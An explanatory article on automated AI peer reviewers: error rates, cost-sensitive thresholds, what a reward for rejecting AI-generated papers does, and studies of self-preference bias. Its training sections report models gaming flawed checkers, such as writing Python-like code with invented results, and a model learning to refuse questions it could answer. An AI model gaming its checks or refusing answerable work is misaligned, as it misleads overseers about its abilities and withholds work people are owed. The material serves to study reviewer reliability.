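# Rewarding automated research reviewers for rejecting AI-generated papers

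## Automated reviewers, their two kinds of error, and what a reward for rejecting does

An automated reviewer is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), or a program built around one, that reads a research paper and returns a review with a decision to accept or reject it. Before 2023, software could do only parts of this work, such as predicting from a paper's abstract whether a conference would accept it. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models began to process full manuscripts and produce credible reviews around that year. The simplest way to build such a reviewer is to give a general-purpose model a conference's guidelines and ask for a decision. Some developers also train the model on reviews by human experts; OpenReviewer, for instance, was trained on 79,000. Others split the job among several copies of a model, so that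 one copy examines the experiments while another looks at clarity.

Much of the demand for automated reviewers comes from AI systems that write papers, called writers from here on. The AI Scientist, which *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* presented in *Nature* in 2026, generates research ideas, runs the experiments, drafts the manuscript and then reviews it. Sakana AI, which developed the system, prompted the reviewing part to act as an area chair, the person who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, and had it combine five separate reviews into one decision.

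A reviewer in this kind of system can do two jobs. It can act as a filter, deciding what happens to each finished paper. It can also provide the scores used to train the writer. Developers have the writer produce many papers, have the reviewer score them, and adjust the writer to do more of whatever scored well. CycleResearcher, one of the systems Wu and colleagues survey, is trained this way.

Either job goes badly if the reviewer accepts too readily, and many do. Wu and colleagues note that models given only a prompt tend to write overly positive and generic reviews. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that supply rewards in training, and finds that outside peer review, too, language models acting as checkers err mostly by accepting what they should reject. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong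 answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. There are exceptions, such as another model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

An obvious remedy is a rejection reward, which is any part of a reviewer's training or selection score that it earns by rejecting AI-generated papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) used one for AI-generated papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The aim was to give its writer a signal that was harder to game. Such a reward might produce a better judge of papers, but it might also produce a reviewer that is merely harsher with everyone, or one that marks down whatever looks machine-written. Telling these outcomes apart takes some bookkeeping.

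### Counting the errors

To count a reviewer's errors one needs a reference decision for each paper, usually the one that human reviewers reached. A false rejection is the rejection of a paper that the reference decision accepted. A false acceptance is the acceptance of a paper that the reference decision rejected. (Statisticians call them false negatives and false positives.) Suppose a conference received 100 papers and its human reviewers accepted 30, and an automated reviewer then judged the same 100:

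| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accepted | 24 | 6 (false rejections) | 30 |
| Humans rejected | 21 (false acceptances) | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The reviewer's acceptance rate, the share of all papers it accepts, is 45%. Its false-rejection rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%, and its false-acceptance rate is 21 out of 70, or 30%. It agrees with the humans on 73 papers, for an accuracy of 73%.

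That last figure is less impressive than it may seem, because a reviewer that rejected every paper without reading it would agree with the humans on 70. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always rejecting by averaging the reviewer's accuracy on the papers humans accepted (24 of 30, or 80%) and on those they rejected (49 of 70, or 70%). The reviewer in the table scores 75%. The always-reject reviewer gets 0% on the accepted papers and 100% on the rejected ones, so it scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin would on average.

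All of these numbers measure agreement with people, who are a noisy reference because they often disagree about the same paper. Sakana AI therefore compared its reviewer's balanced accuracy of 69% with the agreement between human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If the human decisions were wrong on 20 of the 100 papers above, a flawless reviewer would reach an accuracy of only 80%, and a reviewer that had learned the committee's prejudices could score higher. Reference labels can be wrong even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of a set of supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

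AI-generated papers often have no human judgments to compare an automated reviewer's decisions against, and without them nobody can count false rejections. Iacob and colleagues, for example, showed none of their generated papers to human reviewers.

### When to accept

Which error a reviewer should try harder to avoid depends on how much harm each one does. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard source on this, recommends choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss, even when that means acting against the more likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

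For a reviewer, let p be the chance that a paper deserves acceptance, given everything the reviewer can see. Let c_A be the cost of a false acceptance and c_R the cost of a false rejection, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the paper is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_A. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_R. Accepting is the better choice when the former is no larger than the latter:

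(1 − p) × c_A ≤ p × c_R, which rearranges to p ≥ c_A / (c_A + c_R).

The right-hand side is the minimum probability of being good that a paper needs to be accepted. If both errors do equal damage, this threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance does three times the damage of a false rejection, it is 0.75, and the reviewer should reject many papers that are more likely good than bad. A high false-rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer is faulty. Over-rejection here means a false-rejection rate higher than the relative damage of the two errors justifies.

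*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, points out that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank the papers correctly. If a reviewer is calibrated, about 70% of the papers to which it gives a 70% chance of deserving acceptance do deserve it. For cases where the probabilities are off, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a procedure that tries possible thresholds on a validation set and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Many automated reviewers return only a verdict, not a probability, but selecting them by a score that weighs the two errors differently should move their verdicts in much the same direction.

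Calibration also depends on where the papers come from. Of the 45 papers that the reviewer in the table accepted, 24 (53%) were good by the human standard. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, judged 100 papers of which only 10 were good, it would accept 8 of the good ones and 27 of the 90 bad ones, so an accepted paper would have a 23% chance of being good. Elkan proves the general formula for adjusting a probability when the share of good papers changes. If AI-generated papers are worse on average, as the argument for treating them more strictly claims, a calibrated reviewer that recognizes them already assigns them a lower p without a bonus for rejecting.

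### Adding a bonus for rejection

Suppose the reviewer now earns a bonus b for every rejection, right or wrong. The expected cost of rejecting falls to p × c_R − b, and the same rearrangement gives a new bar:

p ≥ (c_A + b) / (c_A + c_R).

With both costs at 1, a bonus of 0.5 raises the bar from 0.5 to 0.75. A bonus of 1 raises it to 1, and rejecting everything becomes optimal. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if a wrong decision about an item costs more than the right one. Once rejecting a good paper costs no more than accepting it, the best policy is to reject every paper without reading it.

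A reviewer with mediocre judgment reaches that point at a much smaller bonus. With a penalty of 1 for each error of either kind, the reviewer in the table loses 27, while the always-reject reviewer loses 30. The first collects the bonus b 55 times and the second 100 times, so always rejecting scores higher once b exceeds 1/15, or about 0.07. The papers that the reviewer in the table accepts have only a 53% chance of being good, and a bonus of 0.07 already raises the chance required for acceptance above 53%. A bonus that would make a discerning reviewer somewhat stricter can therefore make a weak one worthless, because it does better by rejecting everything. Nobody can tell how large a bonus is safe without first knowing how well the reviewer judges.

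Rewarding only correct rejections would be much safer. It has the same effect as adding the bonus b to c_A, the penalty for a false acceptance. With c_R as the penalty for a false rejection, the bar for acceptance becomes (c_A + b) / (c_A + b + c_R), which approaches 1 as b grows but never reaches it. When both penalties and the bonus are 1, the bar is 0.67. But this scheme requires knowing which rejections were correct, and for AI-generated papers that is usually unknown.

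A rejection reward pays for turning down AI-generated papers only, and this changes what the reviewer can profit from. Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's estimate, that a paper is machine-written. A rejection then earns b × q on average, and the bar becomes

p ≥ (c_A + b × q) / (c_A + c_R).

With costs of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 again, the threshold for acceptance is 0.525 for a paper that is almost certainly human-written (q = 0.1) and 0.725 for one that looks machine-made (q = 0.9). If both papers have a 60% chance of deserving acceptance, the reviewer should accept the first and reject the second.

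The reviewer therefore earns reward for guessing who wrote a paper as well as for judging it. Suppose half the papers in a batch are machine-written and every paper has a p of 0.6. A reviewer that cannot tell which are machine-written uses a q of 0.5 for every paper, which sets the bar for acceptance at 0.625. It rejects them all, at an average loss of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 per paper. A reviewer that recognizes machine-written text perfectly rejects that half at a loss of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 each and accepts the human half at a loss of 0.4 each, for an average of 0.25. Its average loss is more than a quarter lower, even though it judges quality no better than the first reviewer.

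Holding different papers to different bars can be reasonable. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows each record its own threshold when the harm from an error varies between records. In Elkan's example of card payments, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. If a bad machine-written paper does more damage than a bad human one, it is right to set a higher bar for machine-written papers.

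The reward can also improve the reviewer's judgment. Language models tend to rate machine-written text, especially their own, above comparable human text, a bias known as self-preference. Suppose a reviewer gives machine-written papers a 0.75 chance of being good when the true figure is 0.5, and rates human papers correctly. A bonus of 0.5 for rejecting machine-written papers raises the bar for accepting them to 0.75, which cancels the bias exactly if the reviewer can tell which papers are machine-written. If the bias is smaller, the same bonus overcorrects and penalizes good machine-written work. Either way, human authors whose prose reads like a chatbot's face a partly raised bar.

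### What each error costs in practice

When the reviewer is used as a filter, a false acceptance puts a poor paper into the literature, where other researchers may build on it or waste time finding out that it is poor. Iacob and colleagues warn that automated writers could flood peer review with submissions, and a higher volume makes this error worse. At the 30% false-acceptance rate in the table, the chance that at least one of five bad papers is accepted is 83%, if the reviewer's errors are independent. A false rejection discards good work. A human author can complain or submit elsewhere, but a machine-written paper that fails an internal filter may never be read again.

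When a reviewer's verdicts are used to train the writer, the reviewer's errors accumulate in the writer's behavior. In the common method, the writer makes several attempts at a task, the reviewer scores each one, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when the scores contain random errors. The direction of learning depends on J, which is the share of good attempts the reviewer accepts minus the share of bad attempts it accepts. If J is positive, bad attempts gradually die out. If it is zero, the writer drifts, and if it is negative, bad attempts take over. In the paper's experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs, learning also reversed direction at zero.

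J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. The reviewer in the table has a J of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A reviewer that always rejects or always accepts has a J of zero, so a writer can't learn anything from either.

In that theory the two errors are interchangeable, and noise only slows the writer down. In practice, false acceptances do a little more harm. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that, with J fixed at 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under error-free scoring. This supports setting c_A somewhat above c_R, but hardly justifies a steep bonus. Moderate rates of random error may not matter much. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) inverted the test results for whole groups of attempts at programming problems. At rates up to 20%, the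 trained model stayed on average within one percentage point of its error-free score, although the uncertainty was larger than one point.

A reviewer's errors are rarely random, however, and a writer can learn to exploit a pattern in them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for specific faults they had built in. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and by Gupta and Joshi's account its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it but kept reasoning more or less properly, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. False acceptance did the most harm where the rewarded habit interfered with the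 real task. A paper writer might likewise learn that confident claims or a certain style of abstract win acceptance, and it would then have little reason to run better experiments.

Error rates measured beforehand are a poor predictor of this. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Similarly, a reviewer tested on last year's human papers may do much worse on papers from an AI writer that has been improving against it. This is the best reason for showing the reviewer papers that fooled its predecessor.

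Patterned false rejections did less damage in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. When the checker refused correct answers in a particular mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a sound checker, though it took longer. Gupta and Joshi report that a model whose checker refused correct answers in English began answering in Chinese. Similarly, if a reviewer rejects papers for looking machine-written, the writer could change how they look without improving the research. The parallel is loose because papers, unlike math problems, don't have a single right answer, but disguise would presumably be easier for a writer than better science.

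False rejections can also deprive the writer of training signal. Training compares attempts within a group, so the writer learns nothing from a group in which the reviewer rejects every attempt. *TinyV* (2025), a study of wrongly rejected answers in mathematics, used groups of eight attempts and found that a checker with fewer false rejections left fewer groups in which every attempt had failed, particularly early in training. The share of such groups rises quickly as the reviewer becomes harsher. If a reviewer accepts 30% of a writer's papers, independently of one another, it rejects all eight in about 6% of groups. If it accepts 5%, it rejects all eight in about 66% of groups.

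The writer may also abandon a whole kind of work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or to reply "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. Twelve of the 750 training questions were about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and one model answered them correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. On new questions, the model then declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before. It had not forgotten them, because it got 94% of the refused ones right when "I don't know" was blocked. To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve by hand. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

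Although an AI that writes papers cannot reply "I don't know", it can stop producing replications or negative results if a reviewer rejects the first few. Leniency also did harm in the same study. A model trained under a judge that accepted too much never learned to say "I don't know", and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with the answer key. The damage from strictness was harder to notice, because overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate looked normal while most of a category had disappeared. Taking a majority vote of five different judges didn't help, because they made the same mistake and together rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers.

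## The AI Scientist's reviewer: agreement with human accept and reject decisions

Sakana AI calls the reviewing part of The AI Scientist the Automated Reviewer. The version in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* runs on o4-mini, an inexpensive reasoning model from OpenAI. A program extracts the paper's text from its PDF and puts it in a prompt with the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers. The model then fills in a review form with a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, its confidence, and a recommendation to accept or reject. It does this five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only through randomness in the model's output. The same model, acting as area chair, then reads all five and writes a meta-review with the final decision. For this step, it is instructed to be "critical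 and cautious" and to look for consensus. The model never searches the literature or sees the figures, the code or the experiment logs.

The developers use this reviewer mainly to measure the quality of The AI Scientist's papers. They had the system write papers with eleven language models, and the reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments per paper. Both findings depend on the reviewer ranking papers roughly correctly, but not on how strict it is.

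*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used an older version of the reviewer, built on GPT-4o, to score papers by four AI writers on one machine-learning topic. The writers' average scores were 3.8, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.3. The 2026 reviewer gave what appear to be nearly the same batches averages of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 1.3. The order is unchanged, but every average is 0.7 to 1.0 points lower, so the two reviewers' scores aren't interchangeable.

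### The test against human decisions

The developers tested the reviewer on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. A second set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized those decisions. For comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two human committees judged the same papers.

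| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Always-reject reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |
| Always-reject reviewer, 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |

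In that experiment, the organizers sent about 10% of all submissions to two separate committees. The committees shared no members, and neither knew about the duplication. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* counts 764 of these submissions, excluding withdrawn papers. The first committee accepted 206 of them. The second accepted only 99 of those 206, along with 96 that the first had rejected. If the second committee had picked its 195 papers at random, about 53 of them would have been papers the first committee accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar experiment in 2014 had almost the same result, with each committee rejecting about half of what the other accepted.

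Sakana AI announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance", and on balanced accuracy it does, within the margins of error. The comparison is loose, as the developers acknowledge, because the AI judged ICLR papers and the humans judged NeurIPS papers. Human committees had accepted 35% of the papers in the first ICLR set, 44% in the second and 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy corrects for these different acceptance rates, but not for a different mix of clear and borderline cases. The developers had little choice, because no other major machine-learning conference published all its decisions and no other recent experiment measured how consistent human committees are.

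In *AI meets Peer Review*, Shah raises the more basic objection that past review scores are themselves subjective and biased, and may not capture what peer review is for.

### Who errs in which direction

The table correctly shows a lenient automated reviewer and a harsh human committee, but it makes their abilities look more similar than they are.

If humans accepted 350 of 1,000 papers, the reviewer, at its 2017–2024 error rates, would reject about 60 of those 350 and accept about 290 of the 650 that humans rejected. It would accept 58% of all the papers, half of which the humans had rejected. On the 2025 set it accepts about 66%, while humans accepted 44%. Its balanced accuracy is lower on that set entirely because it makes more false acceptances. If only a tenth of a batch of AI-generated papers were good, about five in six of the reviewer's acceptances would be wrong at the 2017–2024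 error rates.

The second NeurIPS committee made 107 false rejections and 96 false acceptances. These similar counts give very different rates, 52% and 17%, because the first is divided by 206 accepted papers and the second by 558 rejected ones. Two equally strict committees that often disagree will produce this pattern at any selective conference, so the 52% reflects how inconsistent human decisions are. A reviewer with a much lower false-rejection rate may just accept more papers overall, and has not necessarily found good papers that people overlooked.

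Plain accuracy does not show any of this. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer and the always-reject reviewer each agreed with the human decision 65% of the time. Even the human committee did barely better than always rejecting. It agreed with the first committee on 561 of the 764 papers, while a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed on 558.

The developers also emphasize the F1 score, on which their reviewer beats the human committee by 0.62 to 0.49. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reviewer's acceptances that humans also accepted and the share of human-accepted papers that the reviewer accepted. (The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two when they differ a lot.) A reviewer that rejects everything gets zero, but one that accepts everything would score 0.52 on the older ICLR papers and 0.61 on those from 2025, both above the human committee's 0.49.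 The human committee was scored on NeurIPS papers, where accepting everything would score only 0.42 because the first committee accepted a smaller share of them. Compared with accepting everything, the Automated Reviewer is ahead by 0.10 and 0.06 on its two sets and the human committee by 0.07 on its own, so the reviewer's apparent advantage over humans mostly disappears.

### How the leaning changes with model and prompt

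Before choosing o4-mini, the developers tried the same reviewing prompt with several models. They also tried adding an instruction either to accept or to reject when uncertain.

| | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% | 0.72 |
| o4-mini, accept when uncertain | 88% | 0% | 0.56 |
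| o4-mini, reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% | 0.73 |

The balanced accuracies are uncertain by 0.10 or more, so small differences between rows mean little. The differences in how readily the models accept papers are far too large to be noise. One model accepted three quarters of the papers that humans had rejected, and another rejected nearly nine in ten of the papers that humans had accepted.

The last row tests an instruction to reject when uncertain, which is directly relevant to rewarding reviewers for rejecting. The instruction cut o4-mini's false acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised its false rejections from 15% to 41%. Plain accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the reviewer became stricter without becoming a better or worse judge. The developers saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt, which is reasonable if the purpose is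 to compare writers. For screening papers, the stricter prompt looks preferable. More elaborate methods should also be compared with it, because training a reviewer to reject is hardly worth the trouble if it only produces the same strictness as one added instruction.

Other groups have found the same instability. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, ran The AI Scientist's reviewer on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 319. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the reviewer tended to reject everything, so they switched to GPT-4.1-nano, which accepted 17% of the papers. QwQ-32B accepted 69% and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85%. (Iacob and colleagues later measured an acceptance rate of 13% with The AI Scientist's prompt.) The accuracies that Liu and colleagues report imply balanced accuracies of about 0.49 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.50 for QwQ-32B and 0.54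 for DeepSeek-R1. None of the three models did much better than random guessing, which would score 0.50, although their acceptance rates differed by a factor of five.

### What a cut-off can and cannot correct

A developer can ignore the reviewer's verdict and use its overall score instead. The developer runs the reviewer on past submissions and counts papers as accepted if they score at or above a cut-off, chosen so that the share accepted matches the venue's acceptance rate. If the reviewer then accepts exactly as many papers as the humans did, it makes as many false acceptances as false rejections.

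The 2024 version of The AI Scientist needed such a correction. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022, its GPT-4o reviewer rejected 76% of the papers that humans had accepted. Lu and colleagues then counted every score of 6 or more as an acceptance, because accepted papers scored about 6 on average. False rejections fell to 39%, while false acceptances rose from 4% to 31%. The reviewer now accepted about 43% of the papers, close to the 41% that humans accepted, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

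The same table contains a cleaner demonstration, with two models that leaned in opposite directions:

| | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own verdict | 95% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cut-off at 8 | 20% | 61% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, own verdict | 1% | 94% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cut-off at 6 | 22% | 60% | 0.59 |

With suitable cut-offs, both reviewers improved, because their scores contained some information that their one-sided verdicts had not reflected. The two became almost indistinguishable, but neither matched GPT-4o, because changing the cut-off does not change how a reviewer ranks the papers. If a reviewer scores a weak paper above a strong one, no cut-off will accept the strong paper and reject the weak one.

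Liu and colleagues trained a small model to rate research ideas from short summaries of a paper's abstract, contributions, method and experimental setup. They selected the model's top 30% instead of using a fixed score. ICLR had accepted 51% of these papers, compared with the 32% expected from a random selection. Overall accuracy was 69.1%, one point better than rejecting everything. Among the tenth of papers on which the model's predictions were most confident, ICLR had accepted 93% of those the model ranked in the top 30%, although that is only about 30 papers.

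Neither kind of cut-off transfers easily to AI-generated papers. Selecting the top 30% assumes that about 30% are worth accepting, but nobody knows the right share for a new AI writer. The rule would accept 30 out of 100 papers even if none were worth accepting. A fixed score avoids this problem, but a writer trained on the reviewer's scores can learn to exceed it. The fixed score must also be reset whenever the underlying model changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, for example, have different cut-offs.

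### Three AI-written papers at a workshop

The developers could also compare their reviewer with human reviewers on machine-written papers. With the organizers' consent, they submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they are easier to get into. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

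One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated submission. The other two papers did not reach the threshold. People had chosen among the system's ideas and experiments and then selected the three papers from 37 drafts, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the system's typical output.

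With its standard prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the bar for a conference, as did the developers. After the developers adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had favored. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since picking one of the three papers at random would match the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

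With the standard prompt, the reviewer accepts well over half of human conference submissions, but it rejected all three machine-written ones. It also gave none of the papers from an earlier, simpler version of The AI Scientist more than a 5, a borderline accept. A reviewer that is lenient toward human papers is therefore not necessarily lenient toward AI-generated ones, and a developer who wants to know how readily it accepts AI-generated papers has to test it on them.

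The developers examined the favored paper's code and found that about 57% of the test data also occurred in the training data, which makes the reported accuracies unreliable. A reviewer that saw only the manuscript could hardly have found this flaw, however strict it was.

### Newer measurements

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied 3,408 ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly for a decision, it accepted 2,166 (96%) of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. They then had three inexpensive models score each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the conference's decision from those scores.

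They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a general tendency to accept or reject doesn't affect the result. The AI scores alone reached 0.67 to 0.81, while human assessments of the same ten aspects reached 0.86 to 0.88. GPT-5-mini's assessments therefore contained information about quality, even though its verdicts contained almost none.

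The comparison gives the humans an advantage, because Tan and colleagues extracted the human assessments from the same reviews the conference used to make its decisions. In a fairer test, they used one reviewer's assessments to predict the average score from the paper's other reviewers. The single reviewer predicted that average less accurately than the AI scores did in five of six comparisons. Inexpensive models, once corrected for bias, seem to be about as informative as one human reviewer and less informative than a panel. The human judgment most worth adding to the AI scores was whether the evidence supported the paper's claims.

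A correct verdict can also rest on poor reasons. The GPT-4o reviewer from 2024 rejected one of The AI Scientist's papers, but according to its developers it only partly caught the paper's faults, which included a network layer that didn't do what the paper said. Kim and colleagues therefore asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and backed by sufficient evidence, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer.

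That lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the AI could leave out its weaker points. Journals had published all 82 papers, so the study can't show whether good criticism leads to the rejection of bad papers. It does show that finding fault and rejecting are separate habits. The AI reviewers often exaggerated minor issues, while several of the models in the tests above listed many weaknesses in their reviews and still accepted nearly every paper.

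The study also casts doubt on panels of AI reviewers. Criticisms from two different AI models overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one model, so they presumably overlap even more. Combining them reduces random variation but doesn't catch problems that all five miss.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a choice between two proposals, so the model under test cannot gain anything by being lenient or strict. The model has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and all about AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers expressed strong confidence and the two proposals' scores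 differed by at least two points out of five. Even on these relatively clear cases, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the answer only 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Proposals are also harder to judge than finished papers in one respect, because they have no results.

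## Two studies of whether AI reviewers favor AI-written papers

A rejection reward makes sense only if automated reviewers are too generous to AI-generated papers in particular. In their experiment, Iacob and colleagues measured over-acceptance of such papers by a factor of 1.42 to 1.91, but this result does not establish the cause. Reviewers may prefer machine-written text (self-preference). They may also be lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-generated papers may be weak more often. Two studies, a simulation and an analysis of real conference records, suggest different answers.

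### Where the idea of self-preference comes from

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models judge short summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer summaries they had written themselves, and this preference correlated with their ability to recognize their own work.

A model that prefers its own work may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favored their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a model favors its own wrong answer, persisted mostly on questions the model was bad at.

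Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether even this remainder is favoritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right answer, and then it will often vote for a wrong one, whoever wrote it. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one by a different model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

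On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' inferior answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time when judging replies to open-ended requests, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. Across 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Some models favor their own answers, but much of what earlier studies had measured was poor judgment on hard questions.

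### A simulation with matched papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied whole papers, starting with 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. The conference had accepted 41 of them. An automated writer built on a DeepSeek model then produced papers on the same keywords. It generated its own ideas, so the two papers in a pair share a subject but not a research question. The writer also predicted its results instead of measuring them, because Li and colleagues found that existing coding systems could not run experiments and write a full paper without human help.

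The automated reviewer simulates a conference's review process. Three simulated reviewers score the paper, a simulated author replies, the reviewers score it again, and a simulated area chair adds a seventh score. The average of the seven scores determines the decision.

| | Average score | Won its comparison | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
| AI-written papers | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

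The other 8% of comparisons were ties. A difference of 0.28 points on a ten-point scale changed the acceptance rate by 29 percentage points because most scores lie close to the acceptance threshold. Even the AI-written papers that the reviewer rejected averaged 5.79. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with other reviewer models, so it is not specific to one model.

These numbers show favoritism only if the AI-written papers were no better than the human ones. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper outscored the human one by the most (6.5 to 5.68 on average) and asked people which paper was better. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%.

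The thirteen annotators were computer scientists at graduate level or above. Three were co-authors of the study, and seven had reviewed papers before. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. Of the 30 judgments, 17 favored the human paper, 10 favored the AI paper and 3 favored neither. Coin flips would split the 27 clear choices at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, since two judgments of the same pair are not independent. Li and colleagues also removed figures, references and appendices to hide the papers' origin, which they suspect made the human papers in particular look incomplete. The human papers' lead might otherwise have been bigger.

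The way Li and colleagues selected the pairs also limits the check. Any imperfect reviewer sometimes overrates one paper in a pair, and the pairs with the largest gaps will include many of these errors. An unbiased reviewer would make similar errors in favor of human papers, but they did not have people judge the pairs in which the human paper was furthest ahead. They fairly describe the exercise as a targeted sanity check. It suggests that people did not agree with the reviewer where it considered the AI-written paper clearly better. How the two sets of 100 papers compare overall remains unknown.

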